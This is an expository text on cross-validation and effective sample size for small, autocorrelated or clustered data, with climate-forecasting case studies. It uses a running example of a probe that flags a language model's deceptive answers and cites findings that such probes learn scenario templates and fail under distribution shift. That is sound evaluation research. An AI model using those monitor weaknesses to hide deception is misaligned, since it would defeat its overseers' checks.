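# Validating learned models on few, autocorrelated and in-distribution evaluation data

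## What held-out performance means

Held-out performance is the average loss of a learned model on cases not used to fit it. People use it to predict how well the model will do on cases nobody has seen yet. Nearly every way of estimating it involves hiding some of the data from the fitting procedure, then scoring the model on the hidden data. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces this approach to Larson, who observed in 1931 that people usually apply a regression equation to data other than the data it came from. Papers by Stone and Geisser in the mid-1970s set out the general form of cross-validation, the best-known version of the approach.

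Testing a model on held-out data works best when there is plenty of data, the cases are independent of one another, and they resemble the cases the model will later be used on. Many evaluations meet none of these conditions. A seasonal climate forecast may rest on 28 years of records in which each month is similar to the one before. A test of whether an AI system deceives its users may consist of a few dozen conversations that one team wrote to a common pattern.

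### Why the training error flatters

A loss function takes a prediction and the true outcome and returns a number, which is zero when the two agree and usually grows as they diverge. Squared error is a common choice for quantities. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training set is the data used to fit the model, and the test set is the data used only to score it. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes the model, which is the finished function that turns features into predictions, from the learner, which is the algorithm that produces the model from data.

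A simple learner predicts the average of the numbers it is trained on. If four years of rainfall were 2, 4, 6 and 8, it predicts 5 for every year. The squared errors are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the mean squared error on the training data is 5. To measure the held-out error, we predict each year from the other three. Without the year that had 2, the average is 6, so the prediction misses by 4 instead of 3. The squared errors for the four years are now 16, 1.8, 1.8 and 16, so the held-out error is about 8.9.

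The gap arises because each training year pulls the average towards itself. If the years are independent with variance σ², the expected error is σ²(1 − 1/n) on the n training years and σ²(1 + 1/n) on a new year. With four training years, these are 0.75σ² and 1.25σ². Lei explains more generally that the same noise enters both the fit and the score, and Efron called the resulting gap "optimism".

An average is about as rigid as a model can be, and flexible learners do far worse. Wright and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions and makes one prediction for each final group. If the tree keeps splitting until every group holds a single training case, its training error is zero. The training error would be zero even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss, and the tree would then be wrong on half of new cases. Overfitting means fitting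 the training data so closely that predictions on new data get worse.

### Three errors that go by one name

"The model's error on unseen data" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

- The **error of the fitted model** is the expected loss of the one model in hand on a new case from the distribution that produced the training data.
- The **average error of the procedure** is what that quantity averages out to if the same learner runs again and again on fresh training sets of the same size.
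- The **error in deployment** is the expected loss of the model in hand on the cases it actually meets in use, wherever those come from.

To put numbers on these errors in the rainfall example, suppose rainfall really has a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 6. The fitted model always predicts 5, so its error is 6 + 0.5² = 6.25. The average error of the procedure is higher, at 6 × 1.25 = 7.5, because the average of the four years in hand happened to fall closer than usual to the true mean. If the climate then turns wetter, so that the mean rises to 7.5 and the variance stays the same, the error in deployment is 6 + 2.5² = 12.25, which no analysis of the original four years could have revealed.

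Someone about to deploy a particular model presumably wants that model's error, while someone comparing learners wants each learner's average error over models fitted to different training sets. Cross-validation estimates the average better, at least in the settings where anyone has proved it. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, studied ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a straight-line relationship, with independent Gaussian noise of constant variance. They proved that, for given features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's error. As they point out, if two teams had identical features and independently drawn outcomes, each could judge its own model just as well using the other team's cross-validation estimate.

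With a fixed number of features, the difference between the two targets becomes negligible relative to the noise in the estimate as the number of observations grows. The difference matters when there are many features relative to observations, as with a classifier that reads thousands of values from each of a few hundred examples. Such classifiers seldom use plain least squares, so the theorem gives reason for caution but doesn't prove that the difference matters for them.

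If an evaluator fits a model once, scores it on a separate test set of independent data and doesn't change it afterwards, the score is an unbiased estimate of that model's own error. People often refit on all the data after testing so as not to waste any. The score is then no longer guaranteed to be an unbiased estimate of the shipped model's error, because the refitted model hasn't been tested.

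### Leaving out one, k, or a fold

Hiding each rainfall year in turn was leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model n times for n observations, each time on n − 1 cases. For linear regression, one fit to all the data is enough. Tippett (2010), in *Pitfalls of cross validation*, recalls that the held-out error of a case equals its training error divided by 1 − v, where v measures how strongly the case influences its own prediction. For a plain average, v is 1/n, so each of the four misses above grows by a factor of 4/3.

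Tippett also uses the average to show that a score can be misleading. Leaving out a wet year lowers the average of the remaining years, and leaving out a dry year raises it. If the observed values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the held-out predictions are therefore 6, 5.3, 4.7 and 4, in reverse order. The correlation between predictions and observations is −1, although the model is merely uninformative.

K-fold cross-validation usually takes less computation than leave-one-out. The evaluator divides the data, usually after shuffling them, into K parts of roughly equal size, called folds, and uses each fold once as the test set while fitting on the rest. With 20 observations, K = 5 gives five fits on 16 observations each, and K = 20 is the same as leave-one-out. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) stress in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that each observation is scored once and is also used to fit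 the models that score the other folds. The scores are therefore not independent, even when the observations are.

All these schemes fit on fewer cases than the evaluator has, which slightly changes what they estimate. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, show that for independent data the expected value of the estimate depends only on the size of the training sets, not on how the data are split. Leave-one-out on four years of rainfall estimates the average error of a procedure trained on three years, which is 6 × (1 + 1/3) = 8 in expectation, compared with 7.5 for training on all four. Most learners improve with more data, so the estimate is usually slightly pessimistic, and more so as the test portion grows. O'Connell and Speiser treat the error at the smaller training size as the quantity to estimate.

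Leave-k-out has more than one meaning. In the statistical literature, it means removing every possible set of k observations in turn. Arlot and Celisse define it this way but call it leave-p-out (they also write V where others write K for the number of folds). With 20 observations and k = 3, this requires 1,140 fits, one per set, which is why people turned to folds.

Forecasters often use "leave-k-out" to mean removing a run of k neighbours. Tippett describes a climate forecasting tool that leaves out three consecutive years, fits on the rest, forecasts only the middle year, and then moves the window along. The documentation for *LeaveOneYearOut* in XCast, a climate forecasting library, likewise uses "Leave-N-Out" for a window of constant size. A series of 20 observations contains only 18 complete runs of three.

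The difference in computation matters less than the difference in how close the training data is to the value being predicted. An observation that is not at either end of the series appears in 171 of the 1,140 sets of three, and only one of those sets also contains both of its neighbours. In the other 170 splits, the model trains on at least one value right next to the one it has to predict. This never happens when the evaluator removes a run and scores the middle. Two papers that both report "leave-3-out" results on a time series may therefore have measured very different things.

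### Few, dependent, in-distribution

Neighbouring values matter because of autocorrelation, the correlation between values of one series a given number of steps apart. For example, warm months tend to follow warm months. A related pattern, which doesn't depend on time order, appears among observations that share a source, such as pupils at one school or turns in one conversation. Such a group is called a cluster.

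A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour is the same at all times, so its past is a fair guide to its future. Daily sales with a strong weekly rhythm are not stationary, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes a random split that puts every Sunday in the test set, so the model is trained on none. Mixing describes how the dependence between past and future fades as the gap between them grows. The mixing coefficient β(d) measures how much the past and the future d steps later still depend on each other, and it is zero when they are independent. Neither property implies the other. If you toss a coin once and record that same result every day forever, the series is stationary, but its future always depends on its past. Independent readings around a steadily rising mean have no such dependence, but they are not stationary.

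Having few test cases makes an error estimate imprecise but doesn't bias it. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% will make between one and eight errors on 40 independent cases about 97% of the time, so its measured error rate could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 20%. A small dataset also forces a trade-off between testing and training, since each case set aside for testing is one fewer to learn from.

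Dependence between observations makes the effective sample size smaller than the number of observations. It also lets information about the test cases reach the model during fitting. This is called leakage, and it biases the performance estimate upward. Tippett gives the example of a model that predicts sea-surface temperatures six months ahead from 28 years of monthly maps, using a number of spatial patterns chosen by cross-validation. Leaving out one month at a time led to a choice of 66 patterns and a mean correlation of 0.64. Leaving out a whole year at a time led to a choice of 6 patterns, and the correlation fell to 0.42. Some of that drop comes from using a smaller model, but leakage was also why cross-validation chose the larger one.

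Whether a neighbouring observation in the training set counts as a leak depends on the task. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) illustrates this with time series. Leave-one-out is a sensible way to judge how well a model fills in a missing value, because the values on both sides will also be available in real use, whereas a forecast has only the earlier ones.

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the training data. An error estimate from such data may be precise and unbiased for that distribution, but it can mislead an evaluator who reads it as the error in deployment, where the data may be distributed differently. This difference is called distribution shift, and more test data of the same kind make the estimate more precise without correcting for it. Statistical guarantees for language models often assume that the available data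 represent those in deployment. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a method for deciding when a model should decline to answer. Its guarantee treats the available prompts as an independent sample of what future users will type, although Dobriban notes that we do not fully know that distribution.

### A probe for deceptive answers

An invented example has all three difficulties. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Suppose a team trains a probe to flag deceptive answers and tests it on 40 conversations of 30 turns each. Each turn contains one answer from the language model, labelled honest or deceptive, so there are 1,200 answers to score. The loss is 1 for a wrong flag and 0 for a right one. The team wrote the conversations from four scenario templates, ten from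 each. In one template, the model might play a seller who knows of a fault in a car. The training conversations are different but come from the same four templates.

The 1,200 turns come from only 40 conversations, which are based on only four templates. Turns in the same conversation share a topic, a tone and often the same lie, and adjacent turns are the most alike, so the set provides less evidence than 1,200 independent turns would. If the team also tried to refit the probe within this set using shuffled 5-fold cross-validation on single turns, each held-out turn would have about 23 of the other 29 turns from its conversation in the training data.

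The three errors differ here too. The error of the fitted model is this probe's error rate on fresh conversations from the four templates. The average error of the procedure is the error rate the team would get, on average, if they repeated their recipe with new training conversations. The error in deployment is the probe's error rate among real users, who don't write from the templates.

Published work suggests that the worry about templates is justified. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small language model's lies about geography. The probe also separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history, with an area under the curve of 1.0. (This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, and guessing gives 0.5.) But the paper notes that the lies in all three subjects shared a template, so the probe may have learned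 the template rather than a general sign of lying. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports a wider pattern in which probes score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but are severely fragile once the distribution shifts.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the instructions a language model receives before a conversation begins) explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, far more than the choice of training data or the layer the probe reads. If such wording matters this much, a test set that reuses four fixed scenarios may hold constant what is most likely to change in deployment.

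## Counting how many independent observations the data hold

The precision of an average score depends on the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the average the same variance as the dependent data do. The invented probe test has 1,200 scored answers from 40 conversations, which follow four templates, and any of these three numbers could be mistaken for the sample size. Its effective sample size is about 124 if scores from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3.

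### The variance of an average

The variance of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. *Time series analysis of the response of measurement instruments* (2012) extends this rule to an average of many readings. Take n values from a stationary series with variance σ², and write ρ(d) for the autocorrelation between values d steps apart. The series contains n − d pairs at distance d, and each pair adds 2σ²ρ(d) to the variance of the sum. Dividing by n² gives

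variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − d/n) ρ(d)], with d running from 1 to n − 1.

For independent values the bracket equals 1, which leaves σ²/n. The effective sample size is n divided by the bracket. For example, two values with a correlation of 0.5 have a bracket of 1.5, so their effective sample size is 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

*A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), which deals with fluid simulations, uses this exact version. If the series is much longer than its memory, the weights 1 − d/n are close to 1 wherever ρ(d) is large enough to count, and a simpler formula does nearly as well:

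effective sample size = n / (1 + 2 Σ ρ(d)).

In a first-order autoregression, each value's deviation from the mean is φ times the previous deviation, plus fresh noise. The autocorrelations are φ, φ², φ³ and so on, which add up to φ/(1 − φ), so the effective sample size is n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). With φ = 0.8, 200 points have an effective sample size of about 22 (22.7 with the exact weights), and the standard error of their average is three times what it would be for independent data. If φ is negative, so that high values tend to follow low ones, the effective sample size is larger than n.

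Some fields describe memory by a decay time τ, with autocorrelations that fall as e^(−d/τ). For slow decay, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the approximation n/(2τ), or one independent value for every two decay times. At φ = 0.8 the decay time is about 4.5 steps, so the approximation again gives 22.

### A correlation has a different count

Forecasters often report skill as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which needs a different count of independent observations than an average does. Suppose the two series are independent of each other and both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their sample correlation is then roughly the average of the products of paired values. The autocorrelation of those products at lag d is one series' autocorrelation at that lag multiplied by the other's. If both series are first-order autoregressions with φ = 0.8, the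 products have autocorrelations of 0.64, 0.64² and so on, and 200 pairs are equivalent to 200 × 0.36/1.64, or about 44, independent pairs.

Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999) give this formula in *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* and point out that, when autocorrelation is strong, the count of independent observations for a correlation can be up to twice the count for an average. The forecasting library climpred (documented in *effective sample size*) applies the formula using only the autocorrelation one step apart, which assumes that both series follow a first-order autoregression. If either series has no autocorrelation, the products of the paired values have none either, so all 200 pairs count as independent, however persistent the other series is.

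The reduction can still be severe. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) gives cases in which 480 monthly values (40 years) are worth about 50 or 25 independent ones for estimating a correlation. The formula gives about 50 when both series have φ = 0.9 and about 25 when both have φ = 0.95.

Ignoring autocorrelation can make unrelated signals look related. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, used brain scans to correlate activity in one region of one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's. Any relationship had to be accidental, so a test at the 5% level should have flagged about six regions. The ordinary test flagged 40, and the test corrected for autocorrelation flagged three.

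Afyouni and colleagues also object to the usual formula because its derivation assumes that the true correlation is zero. This assumption is fine for testing whether a forecast has any skill, but less suitable for estimating the uncertainty of a skill clearly above zero, because the formula omits the dependence between forecasts and outcomes.

### Clusters and the design effect

The same reasoning works for clusters, with membership taking the place of distance in time. Suppose each cluster has m values, any two values in a cluster have correlation r, and values in different clusters are independent. Every value is then correlated with m − 1 others, and the bracket becomes

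design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

For the probe, m is 30. With r = 0.3 the design effect is 9.7, so the 1,200 turns carry about as much information as 124 independent ones. If the probe's error rate is 10%, its standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. Treating the turns as independent would give 0.9. If the correlation varies between pairs of turns, for example because adjacent turns are more alike than distant ones, r is the average over all pairs in a conversation.

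Doubling the length of each conversation to 60 turns raises the effective sample size only from 124 to 128, and no number of turns can raise it above 40/0.3, which is about 133. Doubling the number of conversations from 40 to 80 raises it to 247. When every turn has the same weight, unequal conversation lengths lower the effective sample size. Twenty conversations of 10 turns and twenty of 50 also total 1,200 turns, but at the same correlation their effective sample size is only about 88.

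The calculation so far treats conversations as independent, which is doubtful when ten of them share a template. Suppose turns from different conversations on the same template have a correlation of 0.05. Each turn is then correlated at 0.3 with the 29 other turns in its conversation and at 0.05 with 270 turns in the other nine conversations. The bracket grows to 23.2, and the test set holds the equivalent of about 52 independent observations. Whether to include this second layer depends on the error the team wants to estimate. Differences between templates add no uncertainty to the error on fresh conversations from the same four templates, because those templates are fixed. They do add uncertainty to the error on new templates, and four templates are very few to estimate it from.

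### Losses for the variance, features and labels for the gap

The autocorrelations of the inputs, outcomes, errors and losses often differ a good deal. The score is an average of losses, so its variance depends on the autocorrelation of the losses. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) states this dependence for test losses that form a stationary series. An evaluator comparing two models on the same cases needs the autocorrelation of the difference between their losses.

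In the earlier autoregression with φ = 0.8, a model that knows φ and predicts each value from the previous one makes errors that consist only of each step's new noise, so 200 squared errors count as 200 independent observations. A model that always predicts the long-run mean makes errors as autocorrelated as the series itself. If the noise is Gaussian, this model's squared errors have autocorrelations of 0.64, 0.64² and so on, and 200 of them count as 44 independent observations. For estimating its average error, which shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, the 200 errors count as only 22.

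Leakage depends instead on how strongly the features and labels in the training data are still related to those in the test data, and the gap around a test block should be chosen based on this dependence. Li bounds the possible bias using the joint mixing coefficient of features and labels. The bound holds for any learner, so it is the same for both models above. Independent losses therefore don't prove that a gap is unnecessary.

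Labels computed over overlapping periods can be dependent even when the raw data are independent. In one of Li's examples, daily returns are independent, but each label is the sum of the next H returns. Two labels d days apart share H − d returns, so their correlation is (H − d)/H until d reaches H and zero after that. With H = 20, labels on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.95, and 3,000 daily labels give about as precise an estimate of the average label as 150 independent labels would.

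The formulas for the effective sample size leave out one further source of dependence, the training data that the models in a cross-validation share.

### Estimating the dependence from a short record

So far we have treated the autocorrelations as known. In practice they have to be estimated from the same few data, and estimates from short records are usually too small.

An evaluator who doesn't know the true mean subtracts the sample mean, which is closer to the data. *Practical Realization of Bessel's Correction for a Bias-Free Estimation of the Auto-Covariance* (2023) shows that the sample variance is then too low by exactly the variance of the sample mean. With 20 values and φ = 0.8, that is 35% of the true variance. The covariance between neighbours shrinks by a similar amount, so the ratio of the two expected values is about 0.64 instead of 0.8. The simple formula then gives 4.4 independent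 values instead of 2.2. Adding back the variance of the sample mean would remove the bias, but that variance is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

Using every available lag makes the estimate worse. The four years of rainfall in the earlier example, 2, 4, 6 and 8, have deviations of −3, −1, 1 and 3 from their average. The usual estimator divides the sum of products at each lag by the sum of squares, which gives autocorrelations of 0.25, −0.3 and −0.45. They add up to −0.5, so the bracket is zero and the effective sample size is infinite. This happens with any data, because deviations from a sample mean always add up to zero. People therefore have to cut the sum off at some lag. *Properties of the quantum vacuum in non-abelian gauge theories* (2026) adds that without a cut-off the estimated sum stays noisy however long the record grows, because the distant lags contribute almost nothing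 but noise.

There are several rules for where to stop:

- *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* (2026), a study of simulated stars, stops at the first lag that exceeds five times the running value of the bracket.
- Afyouni and colleagues stop at the first lag where the estimate does not differ significantly from zero. For the older formulas they cut off at a fifth of the record's length.
- *Direct comparisons of European primary and secondary frequency standards via satellite techniques* (2019) describes setting negative estimates to zero, which gives a more cautious (larger) variance.

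The significance rule is risky for short records. *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* (2026) explains that the bands on a standard autocorrelation plot test each lag separately against no autocorrelation. For 20 values, the band is about ±0.44. With φ = 0.8, the true autocorrelation falls inside the band from the fourth lag on, although those lags contribute about half of the sum. A small autocorrelation also rules out only a straight-line relationship between values, not every kind of dependence.

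In their air-quality study *Neural Conjugate Aggregation*, Aytin, Demir and colleagues (2026) separated their blocks of data by 36 hours because the autocorrelation of the sensors' errors was outside the band at 24 hours and inside it at 36. It was outside again at 48 and 72 hours, which they attribute to cycles lasting several days, not to the short-range dependence the gap was meant to remove. That may justify the gap, but someone calculating the variance of an average error would have to include those later lags.

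Another approach is to divide the record into batches and see how much their averages vary. UBC-Stat-ML's *Effective sample size* describes the common choice of √n batches of √n values each. If the batch averages are independent, their variance divided by the number of batches gives the variance of the overall average, without any need to estimate autocorrelation. But the batches have to be long compared with the time over which values stay correlated. With φ = 0.8 and 196 values, 14 batches of 14 give an effective sample size of about 32 on average, when the true figure is about 22.

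Bretherton and colleagues also suggest fitting a simple model, such as a first-order autoregression, and calculating the count from that. This makes the estimate less noisy but biases it if the model is wrong. They think an estimate within 10 to 20% is good enough for most purposes, but one from a short record can be off by much more. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* treats its estimate as unreliable when the record is shorter than 50 times the bracket. For φ = 0.8 that means 450 values, so even the 200-point example is too short.

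More data improve estimates of the effective sample size, though slowly. *Estimating the Effective Sample Size for an inverse problem in subsurface flows* (2024) tested common estimators on autoregressions whose effective sample size is known, and warns that the estimators may not converge because their variance grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. But the effective sample size grows in the same proportion, so the relative error should still shrink.

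### When the record is too short to tell

If the evaluator cannot estimate the dependence length from the record, they need information from outside it. The definition of the labels may set a minimum length, as with 20-day returns. A longer record of the same variable, or of a similar one, may show how long the dependence lasts.

Clustered data are easier to handle than a time series, because the team with the probe can calculate one error rate per conversation and get a standard error from the spread of those 40 rates, without estimating r. If r is 0.3, this standard error will on average match the one implied by an effective sample size of 124. If the conversations are independent of each other, the effective sample size is still 40 at the worst possible correlation, r = 1. In a time series, it falls towards 1 as the autocorrelation approaches 1.

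For a time series, it seems best to report a range of effective sample sizes. With 200 values, φ = 0.7 gives an effective sample size of 35, φ = 0.8 gives 22 and φ = 0.9 gives 11. The standard error nearly doubles between φ = 0.7 and φ = 0.9, and a conclusion that holds only at φ = 0.7 is weak.

Software defaults are also worth checking, especially how they handle negative variance estimates. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* notes that the estimated variance of a correlation can be negative, which is impossible for a real variance. When the estimate fails in this way, the paper follows a common recommendation and substitutes 1/n, the value for data without autocorrelation, which is optimistic for persistent data.

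### Counting samples in 84 winters

The North Atlantic Oscillation is a pattern in air pressure over the North Atlantic that affects winter temperature and rain across Europe. In *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature*, Provenzano, Gastineau and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network with 262,225 adjustable parameters to predict the oscillation's strength in November and December. The inputs were maps of sea-surface temperature from one, two and three months earlier. The data covered 61 days in each of 84 winters, from 1940 to 2023, for a total of 5,124 daily samples.

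They held out one year at a time and used the first ten years to choose settings, so the scores cover only 1950 to 2023. The monthly averages of the predictions correlated with the observed index at 0.50, compared with 0.44 for a linear version of the network.

Provenzano and colleagues acknowledge that the daily samples are not independent. They summed the autocorrelations of sea-surface temperature up to the first zero crossing, at 41 days, and found that the data hold one independent sample about every 43 days. That gave them 118 effective samples, or one to two per winter.

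The estimated number of independent samples has a sensible order of magnitude, but it doesn't quite fit the score, because it uses the formula for an average and the score is a correlation. It is also based on the autocorrelation of the inputs, whereas the precision of the score depends on the predictions and the observed index. Autocorrelation usually decays faster in the atmosphere than in the ocean, so both choices probably make the count too low. However, the count assumes 84 winters and the scores cover only 74, which leaves 105 samples at the same rate per winter.

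The network's score still differs from zero by more than chance would explain, even if each winter counts only once. With 74 independent pairs and no real relationship, the correlation would fall beyond ±0.23 only 5% of the time. The network's advantage over the linear model is much less certain. With 118 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is more than the difference between the two models. Both models predicted the same winters, so a paired comparison could be more precise than this standard error suggests.

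The study's scores are also biased, which a larger number of independent observations would not fix. Provenzano and colleagues used the loss on the held-out year to decide when to stop training, so they describe their scores as upper bounds. They also found that after 2001, the only well-predicted strong events were in 2015. If skill really changed around then, the losses are not stationary, and a single effective sample size for the whole period is less informative than it appears.

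### Twenty winters or forty-two

A hindcast is a forecast of a past season, made as if its outcome were still unknown. Shi, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability*, compared hindcasts of the same oscillation from eight forecasting models over 42 winters. They measured it in two ways, from the height of a pressure surface in the atmosphere and from pressure at sea level. Splitting the record in two gave 32 correlations, of which they marked four as significant at the 5% level:

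| Model and measure | 1960–1979 | 1980–2001 | All 42 winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Météo-France, height | 0.26 | **0.59** | **0.38** |
| ECMWF, height | −0.42 | **0.45** | −0.12 |
| Kiel, sea-level pressure | **0.60** | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| UK Met Office, sea-level pressure | **−0.47** | 0.02 | −0.27 |

(Bold marks the significant values. ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.)

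Chance would produce one or two significant results among 32, and one of the four is negative, which means those forecasts tended to be wrong about the direction. Over the full record of 42 winters, only the correlation of 0.38 remains significant. The paper's summary contradicts its table by saying that no model had a significant correlation over this period.

Short records also inflate the skill estimates that reach significance. With 20 independent winters, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, compared with 0.30 for 42 winters. If a model's true correlation is 0.3, an estimate from 20 winters is significant only if it is too high by almost half or more.

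Shi and colleagues take the disagreement between the two periods as a sign that 20 years may be too few. Sampling noise is enough to explain the Météo-France model's change from 0.26 to 0.59. The ECMWF model's change from −0.42 to 0.45 is harder to explain by noise, at about 2.8 standard errors, though it is the largest of 16 such comparisons. The oscillation may really have been more predictable in the later period, in which case the 42-year figure averages two periods with different predictability.

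Shi and colleagues mainly tested an earlier claim that forecasting models underestimate their own skill. They calculated a ratio that exceeds 1 when a model does so, using thousands of random selections of 5 to 40 winters from a set of 42. The ratio was often above 1 with 20 winters, but with 40 it stayed below 1 for every model except one, which just reached 1. Some of the narrowing in the range of ratios was inevitable, because any two selections of 40 winters share at least 38. They report only minor differences when winters could repeat within a selection, but that check still relies on the same 42 winters.

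The earlier claim also rested on forecasts of four-year averages, started every year from 1960 to 2005. Successive forecasts overlap by three years, so Shi and colleagues estimate the effective sample size at around 10, not 46. If the years were independent, the formula for an average would give 11.5 and the formula for a correlation about 17. Any persistence from year to year would lower both. Shi and colleagues add that pooling forecasts started in different months of the same autumn does not multiply the number of independent observations, since they all predict the same winter.

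## Leaving out blocks and gaps around the test points

Holding out one observation from a dependent series hides very little of its information, because its neighbours contain much of the same information. Several cross-validation schemes therefore also remove the neighbours from the training data. They differ in how many points they test at a time and how many they discard.

### Why removing one point is not enough

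Suppose the true level of a series is always zero, and measurements scatter around it with variance 1 and the same autocorrelation as before, φ = 0.8. One model estimates the level at each point by averaging the two neighbouring measurements, and another uses the long-run mean. On a new measurement with unrelated noise, the long-run mean has an expected squared error of 1, while the two-neighbour average has an expected squared error of 1.82, because the noise in the two averaged measurements adds 0.82.

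Leave-one-out reverses this order. It still estimates an error of about 1 for the long-run mean, but only 0.22 for the two-neighbour average. The second figure is right for filling in a missing measurement but far too low for predicting a fresh one.

*Generalized Correlated Cross-Validation (GCCV)* (Carmack, Spence and Schucany, 2011) shows that the expected cross-validation error at a point includes minus twice the covariance between the held-out prediction and the outcome. This covariance is zero for independent data but 0.8 here, which accounts for the whole drop of 1.6.

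Statisticians first studied this problem in curve fitting, where they had to choose the bandwidth, the width of the window over which a smoother averages nearby points. Hart (1991), in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors*, found that when errors are correlated, cross-validation produces extremely rough curves because it favors narrow windows. Carmack and colleagues simulated 10,000 series for each of many settings and found that curves chosen by ordinary cross-validation often had several times the squared error of those chosen by methods that account for correlation.

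How much autocorrelation harms leave-one-out cross-validation depends on the task. *Data-Driven Bandwidth Choice for Density Estimation Based on Dependent Data*, by Hart and Vieu, covers estimating the distribution of a variable rather than a curve through time. For that task, leave-one-out remained optimal for very large samples, and leaving out more points helped only when the sample was limited and strongly correlated.

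### Leave-k-out and h-block

In *Comparison of Two Bandwidth Selectors with Dependent Errors*, Chu and Marron (1991) analysed a remedy they called leave-(2l + 1)-out. The evaluator removes a point and its l neighbours on each side, then scores only that point. This is the forecasters' version of leave-k-out.

The h-block scheme of Burman, Chow and Nolan (1994) makes the same split, with h in place of l. It is leave-k-out with k = 2h + 1. With 100 points and h = 10, a fit that tests a point away from the ends discards 20 neighbours and uses the other 79 points. Points near the ends have fewer neighbours to discard, so the fit that tests the first point uses 89.

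In the example above, the two-neighbour average now has to use the nearest remaining points. With h = 5, these are six steps away and the average's error rises to 1.01, level with that of the long-run mean. With h = 10, it rises to 1.33, and the ranking is correct.

Leave-k-out can fail when errors stay correlated over a long range. Hall, Lahiri and Polzehl (1995), in *On Bandwidth Choice in Nonparametric Regression*, proved that it finds a nearly optimal bandwidth in large samples, provided l is long compared with the range of dependence and short compared with the smoothing window. They then simulated 1,600 noisy points along two full waves of a cosine. Setting l to 40 or 60 worked when neighbouring errors had a correlation of about 0.82, but no plausible value worked when the correlation was about 0.98, and the method chose the narrowest window allowed in almost every run.

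Hall and colleagues used a large sample to rule out insufficient data as the cause of the failure. But by the formula for an average, 1,600 errors with that much correlation carry only as much information as about 20 independent ones, compared with about 160 in the easier case. A rival method that resamples blocks of residuals still did well on the same data, so the shortage of information can't fully explain the failure.

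### Testing a block at a time

*Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data* (Racine, 2000) proposed hv-block cross-validation, which tests several neighbouring points together. The test block contains a central point and v points on each side, so its length is 2v + 1. The evaluator discards another h points on each side of the block and fits the model on the rest. With 100 points, v = 2 and h = 10, the test block has 5 points and the gaps contain 20, which leaves 75 for fitting.

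The test block moves one step at a time, so the 100 points give 96 overlapping blocks. Most points appear in five of them, but the first and last points appear in only one, so the ends of the record count for less. Setting v = 0 gives h-block, and setting h = 0 as well gives leave-one-out. Racine wanted larger test blocks so that the scheme would pick the best model as the data grow, but *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) shows that it remains unproven that it does so.

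Contiguous K-fold cross-validation needs far fewer fits. Its folds are K consecutive blocks of the unshuffled series. With 100 points and K = 5, each model is trained on 80 points and tested on the other 20, so none are discarded. Only test points near the edge of a block have training data close by, but with short blocks that may be most of them. Each middle block is also used to test a model trained partly on later data. Li proves that this is unavoidable for any scheme that both fits and tests on most of the record.

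Purging and an embargo add gaps to contiguous folds. López de Prado popularised both in a 2018 book on machine learning in finance, where a label often covers several future steps. Suppose each label is the sum of the next five values and the test block runs from point 41 to point 60. The label of point 38 then shares values with the label of point 41. Purging therefore removes training points within five steps of either end of the block. The embargo removes further points after the block, because later features, such as moving averages, still contain values from the test period. With an embargo of five points, the evaluator discards points 36 to 40 and 61 to 70 and fits the model on the remaining 65 training points.

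### Leaving out whole clusters

With clustered data, the natural block to leave out is a cluster. Leave-cluster-out fits the model on all clusters except one and tests it on the one left out. If the team with the invented probe refitted it within their 40 test conversations, each fit would use the 1,170 turns of 39 conversations and test on the 30 turns of the remaining conversation. The team wouldn't need to discard any turns if the conversations are independent of each other.

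*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) lists several drawbacks of leaving out whole clusters. The data fix the number of folds, and clusters with very different sizes or different distributions can bias the estimate. Putting several clusters in each fold easily avoids the fixed number of folds. Five folds of eight conversations would need five fits, each on 960 turns, instead of 40 fits. If the conversations differ in length, the team has to decide whether to weight every turn or every conversation equally, and it should decide based on the error it wants to know.

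For 100 observations, the schemes compare as follows. The counts for time series are for a test block away from the ends.

| Scheme | Tested per fit | Discarded | Used for fitting | Number of fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| h-block, h = 10 | 1 | 20 | 79 | 100 |
| hv-block, v = 2, h = 10 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 96 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | 20 | 0 | 80 | 5 |
| Purged 5-fold, five-step labels, embargo of 5 | 20 | 15 | 65 | 5 |
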